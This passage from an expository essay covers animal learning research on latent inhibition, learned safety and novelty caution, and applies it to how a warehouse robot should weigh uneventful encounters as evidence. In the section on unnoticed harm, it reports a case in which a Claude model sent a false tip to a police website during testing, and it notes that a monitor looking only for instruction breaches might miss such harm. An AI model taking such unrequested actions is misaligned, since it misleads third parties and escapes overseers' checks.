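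Critics accepted the measurements but disputed the interpretation. This part of the brain helps turn motivation into movement, so the dopamine may have tracked the mice turning towards the stimulus, and the experimenters reported no measurements of such movements. Raising dopamine between presentations of the stimulus also removed latent inhibition, which suggests that the treatment may have changed how the mice processed their surroundings. The critics also objected to the contrast Kutlu and colleagues draw between loss of attention and associative learning. In Pearce and Hall's theory the two go together, because a stimulus loses associability when the animal learns to predict, correctly, that nothing will follow it.

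The results therefore fit Pearce and Hall's theory better than Wagner's, but the groups were small. The experimenters suppressed dopamine during preexposure in only four mice and raised it in six. Whichever theory is right, the most useful finding for a designer is that later learning changed when the experimenters altered the response to the stimulus while it was still harmless. What an agent does with uneventful encounters can therefore affect how it learns from an accident.

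### Whether habituation and latent inhibition are one process

Latent inhibition may not simply be a later effect of habituation, even though the dopamine response fades as the mice habituate and interfering with the fading changes later learning. Rats that pressed levers while a loudspeaker played noise showed latent inhibition, although they had barely reacted to the noise in the first place. The two effects also seem to need different amounts of exposure. One or two presentations can reduce a rat's reaction for days, but researchers reviewing the evidence in 2015 knew of no report of latent inhibition after so few. However, Kutlu and colleagues note that a single preexposure can produce latent inhibition when the stimulus is a smell or a flavour.

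The lever-pressing rats show that latent inhibition can occur without the fading of a visible reaction. They never stopped pressing when they heard the noise, but they may still have lost attention to it, just as the mice's dopamine response faded. A designer doesn't need to know whether they did, because a robot can pass a familiar machine at normal speed and still give full weight to the first accident.

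The preexposed rats were also slow to lose their fear when the shocks stopped. After 14 daily presentations without shock, their fear had not reliably declined, while the other rats' fear had fallen steeply. In Bouton's account, an old memory of harmlessness competes with the memory of shock, so the shock-free presentations should have revived the old memory and made the preexposed rats lose their fear sooner. A learning rate that stayed low throughout would explain why these rats were slow both to learn fear and to lose it, but the attention theories don't assume that the rate stays low once the animal has fully learned about the shock.

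### Why familiar does not mean safe

An animal may ignore a familiar stimulus because it has stopped attending to it or because it has learned that the stimulus means nothing bad will happen. Psychologists distinguish these explanations with a summation test, in which they present the stimulus together with a known danger signal. A true safety signal reduces the animal's fear. When Kutlu and colleagues ran this test on eight mice, the familiar stimulus did not change how long the mice froze. A new stimulus reduced the freezing, probably by distracting them.

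*Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* (Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a theory by Hall and Rodríguez. A new stimulus makes the animal expect that something may happen. Each time nothing does, the animal learns a little more strongly that nothing follows, until this learning cancels the expectation. The absence of an event then no longer surprises the animal, so the learning stops and the stimulus ends up neutral. The theory also predicts an exception. If a different new stimulus accompanies the familiar one each time, the expectation stays high, the animal learns even more strongly that nothing follows, and the familiar stimulus becomes a safety signal.

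Liberal and colleagues had already found this in rats and then tested it in people with a video game. The players defended a space station, and a coloured light on their control panel later signalled an enemy ship. In the first experiment, with 56 students, players who had seen the light seven times, each time with a different new light, learned to prepare for the attack more slowly than players who had seen it seven times alone. In a second experiment, a light with this kind of history also made players respond less to another light that they knew signalled an attack.

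As with an ordinary preexposed stimulus, a familiar machine's safe record should not lower a robot's caution about an unfamiliar machine next to it. If the theory is right, an animal learns most from harmless encounters when it had some reason to expect trouble. By the same logic, a robot would learn little from a long series of passes during which it already predicted that nothing would happen.

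### People, and preexposure that speeds learning

The human experiments that Byrom and colleagues judged inadequate typically gave people another task. In a widely used version, volunteers count how often a particular group of three letters appears on a screen, while a shape they have no reason to notice appears behind the letters. The shape later signals a rising score, and people who have seen it before take longer to learn this. But they ignored the shape earlier in order to count letters, so they may be slower because they learned to treat it as background.

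Later work has partly met this objection. *Latent inhibition in humans from simple stimulus exposure* (Aranzubia-Olasolo, Nelson and Sanjuán Artegain, 2024) reports two experiments in which the slowing did not depend on a distracting task. Aranzubia Olasolo's thesis, *Attention, interference, and context effects on stimulus pre-exposure in human participants* (2024), describes an effect that depended on neither instructions nor such a task, and rules out interference as the explanation. Players in the space-station game likewise received no information about the coloured lights. So people do seem to show the effect after simple exposure, though there is far less evidence for this than in animals.

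Latent inhibition may also depend on age. Earlier studies suggested that it is present in children of four and five but weaker or absent in older ones, although Mah and Haselgrove (2024), in *A Developmental Trajectory of Latent Inhibition*, point to shortcomings in those studies. In rats, *Adolescent male and female rats show enhanced latent inhibition of conditioned fear* reports a stronger effect in adolescents than in adults. The same paper mentions monkeys that had watched other monkeys play with snakes in apparent safety and did not become fearful when they met snakes themselves. If watching can have this effect, an animal's harmless history may include other animals' encounters, just as a robot's would include other robots' encounters if it shared records with a fleet.

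A harmless history can also speed learning. Holland (2017), in *Stimulus preexposure speeds or slows subsequent acquisition of associative learning*, gave 20 rats 80 harmless presentations of either a tone or a light, then followed both stimuli with sugar solution. The rats learned to wait at the food cup sooner during the familiar stimulus than during the new one. But in the same sessions they moved about less during the familiar stimulus, the usual sign of latent inhibition. Recording only one of these measures would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

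When Holland used two sounds or two lights in the final training instead of one of each, preexposure slowed learning at the food cup. A familiar sound also slowed this learning in conspicuous surroundings but sped it up in plain ones. The measure of general activity showed latent inhibition in all four experiments. Holland concluded that no existing theory accounts for the whole pattern.

*Novelty mismatch as a determinant of latent inhibition* (Haselgrove, Lagator and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar reversal in people. Volunteers saw one stimulus repeatedly in a stream of distracting letters, and later learned that both this stimulus and a new one came before a target. They learned better about the familiar stimulus when the distracting letters kept changing during this training, and better about the new one when the same few letters kept recurring. Learning therefore seems to favour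 whichever stimulus differs from its surroundings in novelty.

Fixman and colleagues simulated one of these experiments. The Pearce–Kaye–Hall equations produced ordinary latent inhibition under both conditions. One of the hybrid models could produce the reversal, but only with a setting outside the range its author allows, and then it produced it under both conditions. An equation that lowers the learning rate with every harmless encounter therefore describes, at best, the usual case.

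### The same slowness in the counting rule

These explanations all describe some process inside the animal, but slow learning could also follow from the evidence the animal has seen. An older review, *Latent inhibition*, proposed that during preexposure an animal learns a "zero correlation" between the stimulus and other events. Byrom and colleagues quantify this idea as how often the outcome follows the stimulus minus how often it occurs without it. If the outcome always follows a new stimulus and never occurs otherwise, the difference is 1. If 80 harmless presentations come before 20 pairings, the outcome has followed the stimulus on only 20 of 100 occasions, so the difference is 0.2, and an animal that pools its whole history has good reason to respond weakly.

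The counting rule, with its two imaginary encounters, pools encounters in the same way. For a new stimulus, a single harm raises the estimated probability of harm to 2/3. After 100 safe encounters, one harm raises it only to 2/103, or about 1.9 per cent, and it would take 100 harms in a row, counting that one, to bring the estimate back to one half.

Animals learn much faster after harmless exposure than the counting rule predicts. In Lubow and Moore's experiment, animals reached the standard after 19 pairings when the stimulus was new, at which point the rule's estimate is 20/21. If the standard always corresponds to that estimate, ten earlier harmless presentations should have raised the number of pairings to 219, but the animals needed only 26. If they were counting at all, they gave the harmless presentations only a small fraction of the weight that the rule does. The Pearce–Kaye–Hall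 equations come closer because the delay they predict stops growing once associability is near zero.

Whether the rule or the animal is more reasonable depends on whether the probability of harm can change. Suppose a robot unpacks glass bottles, and a gentle grip never breaks one but takes longer. If the extra time counts as a loss of 1 unit and a broken bottle as a loss of 20, the gentle grip is worthwhile when a normal grip has more than a 1 in 20 chance of breaking the bottle. The robot handles 100 bottles without breaking any, then breaks the next one.

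If all the bottles come from one large, well-mixed delivery, the chance of breakage is fixed and the slow response is rational. One breakage in 101 bottles suggests a rate of 1 or 2 per cent, so the robot should carry on with its normal grip.

Now suppose the supplier changed to thinner glass after the hundredth bottle. The rule still counts the earlier bottles, so after four breakages in a row its estimate is 5/106, or 4.7 per cent, and the robot still uses its normal grip. Only the fifth breakage raises the estimate above 5 per cent, and by then the robot has lost 100 units.

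If the probability of breakage is fixed and the first 100 bottles are a fair guide to it, the chance that the next four all break is about 1 in 4.8 million. If the glass has changed and the robot starts again from a uniform prior, the chance is 1 in 5. The breakages are nearly a million times more likely under the second explanation, so even a designer who thought a change of glass very unlikely should want the robot to suspect one. The counting rule can't lead the robot to suspect a change, however many bottles break, because it assumes that the probability never changes.

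## How mice relax their caution toward a new object

In most of the experiments described so far, the experimenter decided how often an animal met a stimulus. A wild animal partly decides this for itself, as does a robot that can take another aisle. Caution leads either one to collect less evidence, which makes it harder to find out that the caution is unnecessary.

### From cautious visits to confident ones

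In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let mice choose how much to interact with a new object. Each mouse first explored an empty arena, 60 centimetres square, for 25 minutes a day on two days. The experimenters then taped an inert object, either toy bricks or a rubber dog toy, near one corner and ran at least four more daily sessions. Software tracked each mouse's nose, ears and tail base from above and recorded a visit whenever the nose or tail came within 7 centimetres of the object.

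In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached the object nose first, with the tail behind, and then retreated. Akiti and colleagues interpret this as risk assessment. During the first session, some mice began to let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, which suggests they were less ready to flee. Others did not do this in any session. The differences between mice were stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated strongly with the time it spent there on the second day (0.87) and less strongly with the time it spent there on the fourth (0.66). It did not correlate with the time the mouse had spent in that corner before the object was there.

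A second program divided the videos into short, recurring movements. One of these, a cautious approach, was followed by a particular kind of cautious retreat about 71 per cent of the time. Akiti and colleagues infer that a mouse decides how it will retreat before it approaches.

### What dopamine in the tail of the striatum contributed

The tail of the striatum is the rear end of a large structure deep in the forebrain. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, recorded the activity of dopamine fibres there while mice smelled unfamiliar odours. A new odour produced a strong response, which faded with repetition at a rate that depended on what the odour predicted. In the ventral striatum, further forward, the fibres did not respond to an odour until the experimenters had paired it with a reward. Kutlu and colleagues did find a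 response to a new stimulus in part of the ventral striatum, but they used a noise instead of an odour and measured released dopamine instead of activity in the fibres.

Akiti and colleagues destroyed the dopamine cells that supply the tail of the striatum in 17 mice and compared them with 17 that had sham surgery. At first, every mouse in both groups kept its tail behind it as it approached the object. Later, the mice without these cells spent more time near the object and exposed their tails more often than the sham group. This dopamine seems to hold back confident contact, but the first wary visits happen without it. Among 15 mice with a dopamine sensor, those with larger dopamine responses on the first day spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails.

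To explain these results, Akiti and colleagues propose that the dopamine response provides an initial estimate of the object's threat, based on how intense or conspicuous the object is. In their model, learning extends this estimate back to the moments before contact, so the predicted threat on approach rises over the first visits, then falls as nothing happens. If the prediction crosses a fixed threshold while rising, the simulated mouse starts to avoid the object and learns nothing more about it, so the prediction stays high. Gershman's model also has a danger threshold, but its organism keeps receiving signals whether or not it responds.

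Mice that lost these dopamine cells were bolder with a harmless toy but worse at avoiding something unpleasant, so the loss would not simply make a mouse better at recognising harmless things. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, discuss a 2018 experiment in which mice received unpleasant puffs of air at some water ports. Mice without the cells retreated from the puffs at first, as normal mice did, but they did not keep this up and went on choosing those ports.

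### A model of when to visit and how long to stay

Shen and Dayan modelled the same 26 mice differently. Their simulated mouse starts at a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. It can stay there or visit the object, either cautiously or confidently. It plans as if a predator might exist, although none does. A cautious visit, which represents an approach with the tail behind, yields less information but gives the mouse a better chance of escape if a predator detects it. Visits last two, three or four turns, equivalent to about 0.75, 2.25 and 3.75 seconds.

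The estimated danger grows during a visit, as it would if a predator were gradually noticing the mouse. At the third turn, for example, the chance of detection is

*h*₃ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)

θ₂ and θ₃ are the separate risks of the second and third turns, and the mouse has to learn both. A fourth turn adds another factor. When the mouse returns to the nest, the danger resets to its starting level, so several short visits can be safer than one long one.

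Mice learn these risks with a counting rule much like the warehouse robot's, except that each mouse has its own set of imaginary encounters. An undetected visit counts as a safe encounter for every turn it included. Suppose two mice begin with an estimate of 0.25 for θ₂ and 0.10 for θ₃. The flexible mouse's estimate of θ₂ rests on one imaginary harmful encounter and three safe ones, while the inflexible mouse's rests on 10 harmful and 30 safe. The table shows how the estimated danger changes if both make only two-turn visits.

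| Two-turn visits so far | Flexible mouse, turn 2 | Flexible mouse, turn 3 | Inflexible mouse, turn 2 | Inflexible mouse, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

If neither mouse will stay for a turn whose danger exceeds 0.25, the flexible mouse can stay for a third turn after two short visits, while the inflexible mouse needs 20. Short visits can justify longer ones because anything that might strike at the second turn is also part of the danger at the third. But they provide no evidence about θ₃, because a hazard that strikes only visitors who stay for three turns would never show up in two-turn visits. Two-turn visits alone therefore could not lower the estimated danger at the third turn below 0.10.

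The mouse also needs a reason to approach. Shen and Dayan give it a store of motivation to explore, *G*, which changes at each turn:

new *G* = (1 − ω)*G* + *f*

The mouse uses up a fraction ω of the store during each turn at the object, slightly more on confident visits, and none at the nest. The store refills, up to its original level, at a rate set by the constant *f*, because the mouse may forget what it found or the object may change. The mouse returns to the object almost at once while the store is full, but waits at the nest when the store is low until another visit is worth the danger.

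### Weighting the worst outcomes

The last part of the model determines how much bad outcomes count. A risk-neutral mouse chooses the option with the best average outcome, while a risk-averse mouse compares options by their conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total.

For example, suppose a visit has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. The average outcome is a gain of 0.45, so a risk-neutral mouse makes the visit. But the loss makes up a quarter of the worst fifth of outcomes, which average a loss of 1.75, so a mouse that judges by the worst fifth stays away. Shen and Dayan apply this weighting again at each step of the mouse's plan.

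A risk-neutral mouse that believed the chance of loss was 25 per cent would calculate the same loss of 1.75, so we can't tell from the choice alone whether a mouse is risk-averse or merely pessimistic. If the pessimistic mouse kept visiting, it would eventually learn that the chance was only 5 per cent and approach willingly, while the risk-averse mouse would stay away even if it knew the exact figure.

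Shen and Dayan could not separate the two explanations in the real mice either. The model fitted the behaviour equally well when every mouse was risk-neutral and only their starting beliefs differed. When the mice shared the same starting beliefs and differed only in risk aversion, the model failed because it could not produce the various patterns of short and long visits. A robot's designer can set beliefs and risk aversion separately. As the safe record grows, the robot should change only its estimate of danger, not the weight it gives to a serious accident.

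### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan sorted the mice by how their visits changed:

| Group | Mice | Pattern of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Switched to confident visits, spent a lot of time at the object, then less |
| Intermediate | 5 | Switched to confident visits, with no later drop in time at the object |
| Timid | 9 | Made only cautious visits, which became less frequent but did not stop |

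The boundary between the brave and intermediate groups is not sharp, because the later drop was not statistically reliable in some brave mice.

In the fitted model, all three groups begin with similar estimates of danger for the shortest visits, averaging 0.22 for the brave mice, 0.26 for the intermediate ones and 0.28 for the timid ones. This explains why every mouse started cautiously. Compared with the brave mice, the timid ones expect more danger from longer visits, change their estimates more slowly and give more weight to the worst outcomes.

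The model accounts for many details, but it is quite flexible. Shen and Dayan fitted nine parameters for each mouse to only four or five summary statistics. A reviewer of the first version, *Risking your Tail*, considered the model's internal states only a hypothesis for now, because several explanations could fit such simple behaviour.

The object was also harmless throughout, so every undetected visit was evidence of safety, and the brave mice turned out to be right. The data can't show whether they would have become cautious again after an attack, or whether the timid mice would have done better in an arena with rare attacks. As Shen and Dayan point out, a clever predator could exploit this kind of learning by waiting until its prey had relaxed.

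### Caution that prevents its own correction

According to the model, a timid mouse keeps its visits so short that they provide little evidence about longer ones. Its estimate of danger therefore falls slowly, and its motivation to explore fades before the estimate is low enough for a confident visit. From then on it visits less often and learns even more slowly. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring.

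Akiti and colleagues also think that avoidance stops the learning, but in their model the timid mouse's prediction of threat has risen by then, whereas in Shen and Dayan's it has fallen and the mouse's interest in the object has fallen further. Shen and Dayan's model more easily explains why timid mice kept making occasional visits, because in it the motivation to explore gradually recovers. It also predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, since every visit adds a little evidence of safety, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

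If timid mice hold back because they lack motivation, a stronger reason to explore should help. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* compared nine hungry mice with eight that had eaten. The hungry mice spent longer at a new object and exposed their tails for more of that time. If hunger simply filled the model's store of motivation, they should also have approached the object more often, but they did not. The study attributes its results to hunger suppressing dopamine signalling in the tail of the striatum, which fits Akiti and colleagues' account better.

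Even an ideal learner can become trapped in this way. Meacham and Bergstrom (2018), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, imagine a fox that finds burrows one at a time and must decide whether to dig. Digging up a rabbit gains the fox 1 unit, and digging up a badger loses it 1 unit. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, and in a bad one three-quarters do. The fox knows these figures and at first considers both environments equally likely. It learns what a burrow contains only by digging, and if it walks on, it neither gains nor loses anything.

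Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best strategy, taking into account that digging now also informs later decisions. In their example, after finding one badger, the fox estimates a 75 per cent chance that the environment is bad and keeps digging. It gives up once it has found two more badgers than rabbits, which raises its estimate to 90 per cent. It never digs again, so that estimate never changes.

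In a good environment, the chance that the badgers ever get one further ahead is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. This has to happen twice for a fox to give up wrongly, so the chance of that is 1/9. In the simulated population, 11.1 per cent of foxes in good environments wrongly believed after 20 burrows that they were probably in a bad one. Only 0.2 per cent of foxes in bad environments made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

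Making the foxes more optimistic would free some of them, but Meacham and Bergstrom show that it would lower the average payoff, since foxes in bad environments would meet more badgers. This result depends on each fox learning only for itself. If a fleet of robots shared its records, each test would inform every robot, which would justify more testing than a robot learning alone should do. The fox's mistakes are also unusually easy to survive and detect, because badgers injure but never kill, and in a bad environment they occupy most burrows. With a hazard as rare as the warehouse machine's, a careless robot could take far longer to discover its mistake.

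### A familiar object in a new place

Akiti and colleagues also tested nine mice that had already spent 30 minutes a day with the object in their home cages for between four and seven days. Like the others, these mice explored the empty arena for two days before finding the object there. They still tended to make their first visits with the tail behind, but soon switched to confident ones and spent more time near the object than mice for which it was new. Akiti and colleagues conclude that an object's unexpected appearance in a place is enough to prompt risk assessment, while its unfamiliarity delays confident contact.

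When Shen and Dayan fitted their model to these nine mice, eight counted as brave, one as intermediate and none as timid. The nine mice as a group began with lower and more certain estimates of danger than the brave mice that met a new object. The estimate was almost zero for three of them, but still high enough in the other six to make their first visits cautious. The group also began with less motivation to explore, as one would expect if they had already examined the object at home.

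In the fitted model, these mice were also less risk-averse than the others. This is odd if risk aversion is a lasting trait, since a few sessions with a toy should not change it. Shen and Dayan note that the difference may not be real, because their model can't separate risk aversion from pessimism. They also suggest that some caution remained either because the new surroundings raised the estimated danger or because the mice had forgotten part of what they had learned at home. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would apply to a robot with a complete record.

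### Mice and machines facing the same threat

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared mice with artificial agents on a task with a real but mild threat. Eight thirsty mice had to cross a six-sided arena with obstacles to reach water, while a robot chased them and hit them with an unpleasant blast of air if it caught them. An artificial agent performed the same task in a simulation. It used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for an air blast.

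The mice reached the water without getting caught in 86 per cent of runs, and the agent succeeded in about 80 per cent. About 70 per cent of the mice's routes followed the walls, but none of the agent's did. The mice hesitated near the entrance, where they could not yet see the robot, in 27.7 per cent of runs, while the agent never hesitated in 1,000 runs. Mice avoided the robot after a single blast, whereas the agent typically needed several before it changed its behaviour.

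The agent had little reason for caution, because its instructions made a blast no worse than missing the water and made a later reward worth less than an earlier one. Han and colleagues instead describe it as lacking an instinct for self-preservation. Their first change was to multiply the penalty for a blast by 200 whenever the agent trained on a stored memory of a blast. The agent then took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls, but it still did not wait at the entrance.

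They produced the waiting with a second change. The agent assigns a value to every action it could take. These values differed most when the robot appeared or came close, because one move might then lead to safety and another to a blast. Han and colleagues used the variance of the values as a sign of danger and subtracted it during training, so that the agent learned from

reward + γ × (value of the next situation − *c* × variance of the action values)

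The constant γ makes later rewards count for less, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. With both changes, the agent hesitated in 32.4 per cent of runs, and its average run lengthened from 7.09 steps to 13.89, close to the mice's 14.04. An existing method that penalises every surprising situation did not make the agent wait. Han and colleagues suspect that it discouraged useful moves from danger to safety as well as harmful ones, which is another reason not to base caution on prediction error alone.

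They also gave the task to ChatGPT-4, a language model now several generations old. In a few runs, it produced text about moving cautiously but entered the arena without waiting.

The modified agent still behaved differently from the mice. With training, it began to cross the middle of the arena, which was quicker, while the mice followed the walls however well they knew the task. Han and colleagues think the agent had learned when the middle was safe, whereas rodents probably have an inborn tendency to stay near walls. A high value of *c* could also make the agent too cautious, and a low one could make it reckless. Matching the mice would be a poor way to choose this value for a working robot, because the right amount of hesitation depends on how much harm an accident would do and how much a delay would matter.

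## Deciding which uneventful encounters count as evidence of safety

An uneventful encounter is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous thing would probably have caused harm and someone would have noticed it. In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse that always leaves the object after two turns never learns about a danger that comes at the third. A robot's record of thousands of safe passes can have the same weakness.

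### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose the warehouse machine is either harmless or dangerous. If it is dangerous, it causes harm on a fraction *q* of passes, and the robot notices a fraction *d* of those harms. Assume also that the robot never reports harm that did not happen. An uneventful pass is then certain if the machine is harmless and has a probability of 1 − *qd* if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio in favour of harmlessness is

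1 / (1 − *qd*)

Each uneventful pass multiplies the odds that the machine is harmless by this number. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

If a dangerous machine would cause visible harm on half of all passes, *qd* is 0.5 and each uneventful pass doubles the odds that the machine is safe. If it would do so on only one pass in a hundred, each uneventful pass multiplies those odds by about 1.01. The table starts from even odds in both cases.

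| Uneventful passes | Chance of danger if harm would be seen half the time | Chance of danger if harm would be seen once in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 26.8% |

Sixty-nine passes of the less informative kind provide as much evidence as one of the more informative kind. The figure of one in a hundred can also arise in different ways. The machine may harm something on one pass in a hundred while the robot notices every time, or it may harm something on every second pass while the robot notices one harm in fifty. The safe record would look the same in both cases, though the second machine causes harm 50 times as often.

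### Harm that takes time to appear

A rat that still feels well five minutes after tasting a new food has learned very little about whether the food is safe, because some poisons take hours to act. Rats can connect an illness with a taste even after such delays. *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes a 1967 experiment by Smith and Roll in which animals learned to avoid a taste even when the illness came 12 hours later.

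Longer delays between a taste and illness generally produce weaker aversions to the taste. One explanation is that the memory of the taste fades. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, proposed instead that the rat still remembers the taste but gradually reclassifies it from possibly dangerous to probably safe as time passes without illness.

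To separate these explanations, Kalat and Rozin gave some rats a new solution twice, four hours and half an hour before a single dose of poison. These rats' aversion to the solution was about as strong as that of rats that drank it only four hours before the poison, and weaker than that of rats that drank it only half an hour before. If fading memory were responsible, the second drink should have refreshed the memory and made the aversion as strong as in the half-hour group. Kalat and Rozin found this pattern twice with a protein solution, once with sugar and once, over shorter intervals, with salt. The strength of the aversion therefore seems to depend mainly on how long before the poison the rat first tasted the solution.

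A designer can copy this by giving an uneventful encounter more weight as time passes without visible damage. Suppose a dangerous machine leaks something that damages the wheels on half of all passes. None of the damage is visible at first, half of it shows within three days, and all of it shows within a week. On the day of an uneventful pass, the likelihood ratio is 1. If the wheels are still sound three days later, the ratio for that pass is 1 / (1 − 0.25), or 1.33, and after a week it is 2. A robot that passes the machine ten times a day would have 70 uneventful passes by the end of the first week, but most of them would not yet count in full.

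Rats also seem to need very few safe meals. In another set of experiments, Kalat and Rozin let rats drink a solution for 20 minutes on one, three or seven separate days, then later gave them the solution again and a dose of poison. A single earlier drink weakened the aversion about as much as three or seven did, and still did so three weeks later. Rats could be right to gain confidence this quickly if poisonous foods nearly always make them ill within hours. If such foods did so 95 per cent of the time, one safe meal would have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the food being safe. Few industrial hazards cause harm so reliably, so a robot should not treat one safe pass as nearly conclusive.

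Kalat and Rozin admitted that their rats might have learned only that the taste predicted nothing, which is closer to latent inhibition. In *Flavor preexposure and "learned safety"*, Siegel found that tasting a flavour once slowed rats' later aversion learning and, if no illness followed, made them prefer the flavour. This preference, which lasted 24 days, suggests that the rats had done more than stop attending to the flavour, although they could also have drunk more only because they were less wary of it.

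### Harm that nobody notices

Harm can also happen immediately and go unseen. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the AI company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one, a model sent a false tip to a police website during a test on 18 July. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police had not known either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the message had ended up as spam and never reached investigators.

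Anthropic describes the effects of these cases as minimal, but anyone compiling a record of safe encounters in August would have counted that test as uneventful. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting a form. A monitor that looked only for breaches of those instructions could also have missed the false tip.

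When such a case comes to light, that entry needs correcting, and every other uneventful run that relied on the same checks deserves less weight, because the discovery is evidence that those checks miss things.

The counting rule treats every harm as visible. To correct this, a designer can replace the factor (1 − *p*) for each uneventful encounter with (1 − *dp*), where *d* is the probability that the robot would notice a harm. After 100 uneventful passes, the original rule puts the harm probability at just under 1 per cent. If the robot would notice only one harm in ten, the corrected estimate is about 9.8 per cent. If it would notice none, the estimate stays at 1/2 however many uneventful passes the robot makes.

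Staff can estimate *d* by staging incidents. If they arrange 20 harmless collisions and the robot's sensors report 14, then *d* is roughly 0.7 for collisions of that kind. It may be lower for unplanned incidents, since people tend to stage the accidents they have already thought of.

### Precautions that prevent the harm

A person with panic disorder may sit down whenever she feels dizzy, for fear of fainting. She never faints, but she can't tell whether this is because dizziness is harmless or because she sat down. Psychologists call such precautions safety behaviours. In exposure therapy, patients repeatedly face what they fear, but a patient who keeps using safety behaviours may not learn that the fear is unfounded.

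Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught volunteers that a stimulus signalled an electric shock, which they could prevent by pressing a button. The experimenters then presented the stimulus without shocks, and only one of two groups could still press the button during this phase. That group was still afraid of the stimulus when the button was no longer available, an effect called protection from extinction.

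A reassuring signal can have the same effect. In *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning*, Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty showed volunteers a feared stimulus without shock, but paired it with another stimulus that already signalled safety. This disrupted extinction. When the volunteers later met the feared stimulus alone, they again expected a shock, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, showed that their fear had returned.

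Other studies of safety behaviours have given inconsistent results. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* tests whether the effect depends on how completely the behaviour removes the threat. In both experiments, behaviour that made the threat impossible prevented people from learning that the stimulus had become harmless.

If a precaution makes harm impossible, an uneventful encounter is certain whether or not the thing is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the encounter is not evidence of safety. The volunteers who credited the button for the absence of shocks were reasoning sensibly from what they knew. A robot that used the counting rule would make the opposite mistake and credit the machine for safety that the robot's own precaution had produced.

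The earlier calculation for the warehouse robot assumed that on every slow pass the robot could tell whether the machine had done anything that would have caused harm at normal speed. The robot's ability to tell this depends on what sets off the hazard.

Suppose the machine has an arm that swings into the aisle at random moments, regardless of how fast a robot is passing. A slow robot can see the arm and stop in time. A slow pass is then at least as informative as a normal one, because the robot spends longer beside the machine.

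Suppose the arm swings only when a faulty sensor reacts to something moving fast. Slow passes never trigger it, so even 10,000 of them do not change the odds. When the robot first passes at normal speed, it has no more evidence about this hazard than it had on the first day. In an intermediate case, the arm might swing on half of normal passes but only a tenth of slow ones. If the robot always detects a swing, the ratio for an uneventful slow pass is 1.11, and about seven such passes provide as much evidence as one uneventful normal pass.

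A designer who wants the robot to learn while being careful should prefer precautions that limit the damage but still let the hazard occur, such as a padded bumper. Switching the machine off before each pass is safer, but the robot learns nothing from it.

Self-driving cars raise a similar difficulty when a safety monitor makes them brake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that the braking may have been unnecessary even if the outcome was safe. Later events show whether the monitor was right to let a car continue, but when it intervenes, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, using data from just before the intervention and sometimes modelling how other road users would have responded. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation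 and may not be definitive.

The warehouse robot could use the same method. If it logs the arm's position throughout a slow pass, a simulation can show whether the arm would have hit the robot at normal speed. This works for the arm that swings at random, but for the arm with the faulty sensor it works only if the designer already knows about the fault and includes it in the simulation.

### Harmless encounters in other conditions

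Latent inhibition weakens when the harmful pairings take place somewhere new, and the mice that knew a toy from their home cages were still wary of it at first in the arena. In *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010) suggest an explanation based on statistical inference, in which an animal sorts its encounters into groups, each with its own hidden cause, and bases its predictions on the group the current encounter seems to belong to.

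In the model, the animal does not know in advance how many causes there are. A cause that has produced many encounters is more likely to produce the next one, but a new cause is always possible. After 15 harmless tones from a single cause, the chance of a new cause is 0.1 / 15.1, or about 0.7 per cent, where 0.1 is a constant that Gershman and colleagues chose for their simulations. The animal then revises this estimate using the details of the encounter.

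Suppose an animal has heard harmless tones in one of three possible places, and the next tone comes with a shock. If the animal had no expectations before the experiment, the model predicts that a shock in the same place raises the chance of a new cause to only about 1 per cent. The animal therefore groups the shock with the harmless tones and expects little danger from the next tone. A shock in a different place raises the chance to about 15 per cent, because both the shock and the place differ from the earlier trials. As more shocks follow there, the animal increasingly treats them as a separate group, and the harmless tones slow its learning less.

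If the constant is zero, the animal has to put everything in one group. Gershman and colleagues use this setting to model rats with damage to the hippocampus and rats younger than about 22 days. Both show latent inhibition even when the shocks happen in a different place.

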